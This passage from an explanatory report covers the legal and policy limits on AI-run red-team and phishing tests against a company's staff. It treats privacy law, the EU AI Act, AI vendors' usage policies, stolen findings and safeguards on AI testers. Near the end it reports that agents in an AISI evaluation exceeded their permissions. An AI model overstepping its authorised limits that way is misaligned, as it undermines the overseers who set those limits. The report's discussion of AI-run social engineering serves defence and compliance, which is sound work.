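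The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm the courts hired to investigate found the contract ambiguous and the supervision poor. The law firm thought the state could probably manage security in courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but found the state's authority over the rest of the building unclear. No lawyer for the courts had reviewed the agreement. Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the company hadn't known that the state owned some things and the county others.

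Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued the county and the sheriff. Their lawyer announced that the defendants had agreed to pay $600,000 to end the case (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The testers write that the settlement confirms that their work was authorized (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026, *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*). But the settlement ended the lawsuit without a ruling on who had authority over the building.

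The dispute also overshadowed the test's findings. The same two men had entered two other court buildings undetected, including the one that houses the Iowa Supreme Court. The chief justice apologized for the testing and banned testers from physically breaking in or entering after hours, so the courts can no longer test what a burglar could do at night.

Tarn would need written permission from its landlord as well as its contractors. The people named in the letter also have to know what the contract allows and be reachable by phone in the middle of the night.

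### What the law requires when AI researches employees

An employer's approval of a test doesn't override its employees' rights. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, facts about a person remain personal data even if anyone can find them online. An employer therefore needs a legal basis to have an AI search the web for information about its employees. Employees' consent is a poor basis because few people feel free to refuse their boss. The more likely basis is a "legitimate interest" in security, which the employer must weigh against the employees' privacy.

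The employer must also collect no more data than it needs. If it gets data about people from sources other than them, it normally has to tell them by the time it first uses the data to contact them, although the law makes an exception where telling them would defeat the purpose. A general notice, like the one in Braunschweig, is an obvious compromise. The AI's search may turn up an employee's illness or union membership, which the law protects more strictly. Limiting the search to facts about work probably wouldn't make the test much less effective, since the longest profiles in Braunschweig led to the fewest clicks.

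In Germany, a works council elected by employees has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor their behavior. This very likely includes a simulation that records who clicked. Universities have staff councils with similar powers, and Braunschweig's required anonymous results. Anonymity protects people in a large mailing, but Tarn has only one clerk, so any result about the clerk's decisions identifies the clerk.

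The EU's AI Act doesn't mention phishing simulations, but two of its general rules could apply. One is Article 50, which requires developers of AI systems that talk directly to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under this rule, an AI caller would have to identify itself to the help desk, which would spoil most tests. The article exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting or preventing crime, but a company's private test probably doesn't qualify. The rule probably doesn't cover an email that an AI drafts and a person sends.

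The Act also treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behavior as high-risk, and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using one. (In 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.) Tarn could reduce this problem by not letting an AI score individual employees and keeping test results out of decisions on promotion or dismissal.

### What AI companies allow

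A test can be legal and still break the AI supplier's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans hacking but exempts tests of computer systems that the owner has authorized. Its separate section on fraud bans generating content for phishing or social engineering, with no such exemption. A red team could argue that an authorized simulation isn't fraud, but the wording doesn't make this clear. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also bars agents from impersonating people without their consent, so Tarn would need a supervisor's consent before an agent wrote in their name.

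Anthropic relaxes some of its models' safeguards for security professionals it has vetted. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access. The level for red teams is open only to organizations, allows up to 75 users, and requires background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The usage policy still applies in full, and the program's description doesn't mention phishing tests. A vetted team at Tarn would therefore know that it may attack the company's server, but not whether it may send the clerk a test phishing email.

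OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a similar scheme, now called Daybreak. OpenAI restricts it to systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and treats exceeding that permission as abuse. The application terms under the earlier name list social engineering as abuse but allow authorized security testing, which gives a red team a stronger case than Anthropic's wording does. OpenAI's extra terms for government users prohibit phishing. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, which sets OpenAI's general rules for the agent, also prohibits deceiving people through phishing.

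Vetting makes sense because an agent that can test a company can also attack one. But the rules on phishing mostly restrain honest testers, since a criminal can run a freely available model on a private computer. Both companies could remove the confusion by stating whether they allow a simulation when the employer has authorized it and the staff know that tests take place.

### Stolen tools and stolen lists

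In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had stolen the tools its red teams used to test clients. It published more than 300 countermeasures to help others detect or block the tools. An AI company can respond to stolen access more directly by cutting off the account.

A stolen list of weaknesses is harder to deal with, because it stays useful to the thief until the organization has fixed everything on it. Employees' names are the worst thing to have on the list. Suppose the average employee at Tarn clicks on 10% of phishing emails, but the list names ten people who click on 30%. A thief who writes to ten random employees has a 65% chance of getting at least one click, compared with 97% if he writes to the ten on the list. Tarn can delete the names once it has given those people better protection. Deleting them also makes it easier to comply with privacy law.

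Using an outside AI model can create another copy of the findings. Anthropic normally requires members of its vetting program to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and OpenAI doesn't exempt Daybreak users from retention by default. Retention helps the companies catch a criminal who has passed the vetting, but a record of Tarn's weaknesses may then be stored on a server that Tarn doesn't control.

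### Keeping the tester within its limits

An AI tester may also exceed its permissions, as agents did in AISI's evaluation. AISI has since decided to require a specific justification each time an agent is given internet access. For tests on staff, the safest limits are ones the agent can't change. Tarn could route the agent's messages through a mail server that delivers only to approved addresses, and use a dummy supplier account so that no money can be paid out.

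Human approval before contact, as in Braunschweig, is another safeguard. It works less well for phone calls, because a reviewer can approve the target and the story but not the AI's answers to unexpected questions from the help desk. Someone therefore has to listen and be able to end the call, which takes about as much of their time as making the call themselves.

The reviewer is also a decision point. Someone checking 400 messages on a Friday afternoon may start approving them unread, like Tarn's approver with the invoices. Tarn could slip in a few messages that break its own rules, such as a notice about a Christmas bonus, to see whether the reviewer stops them.
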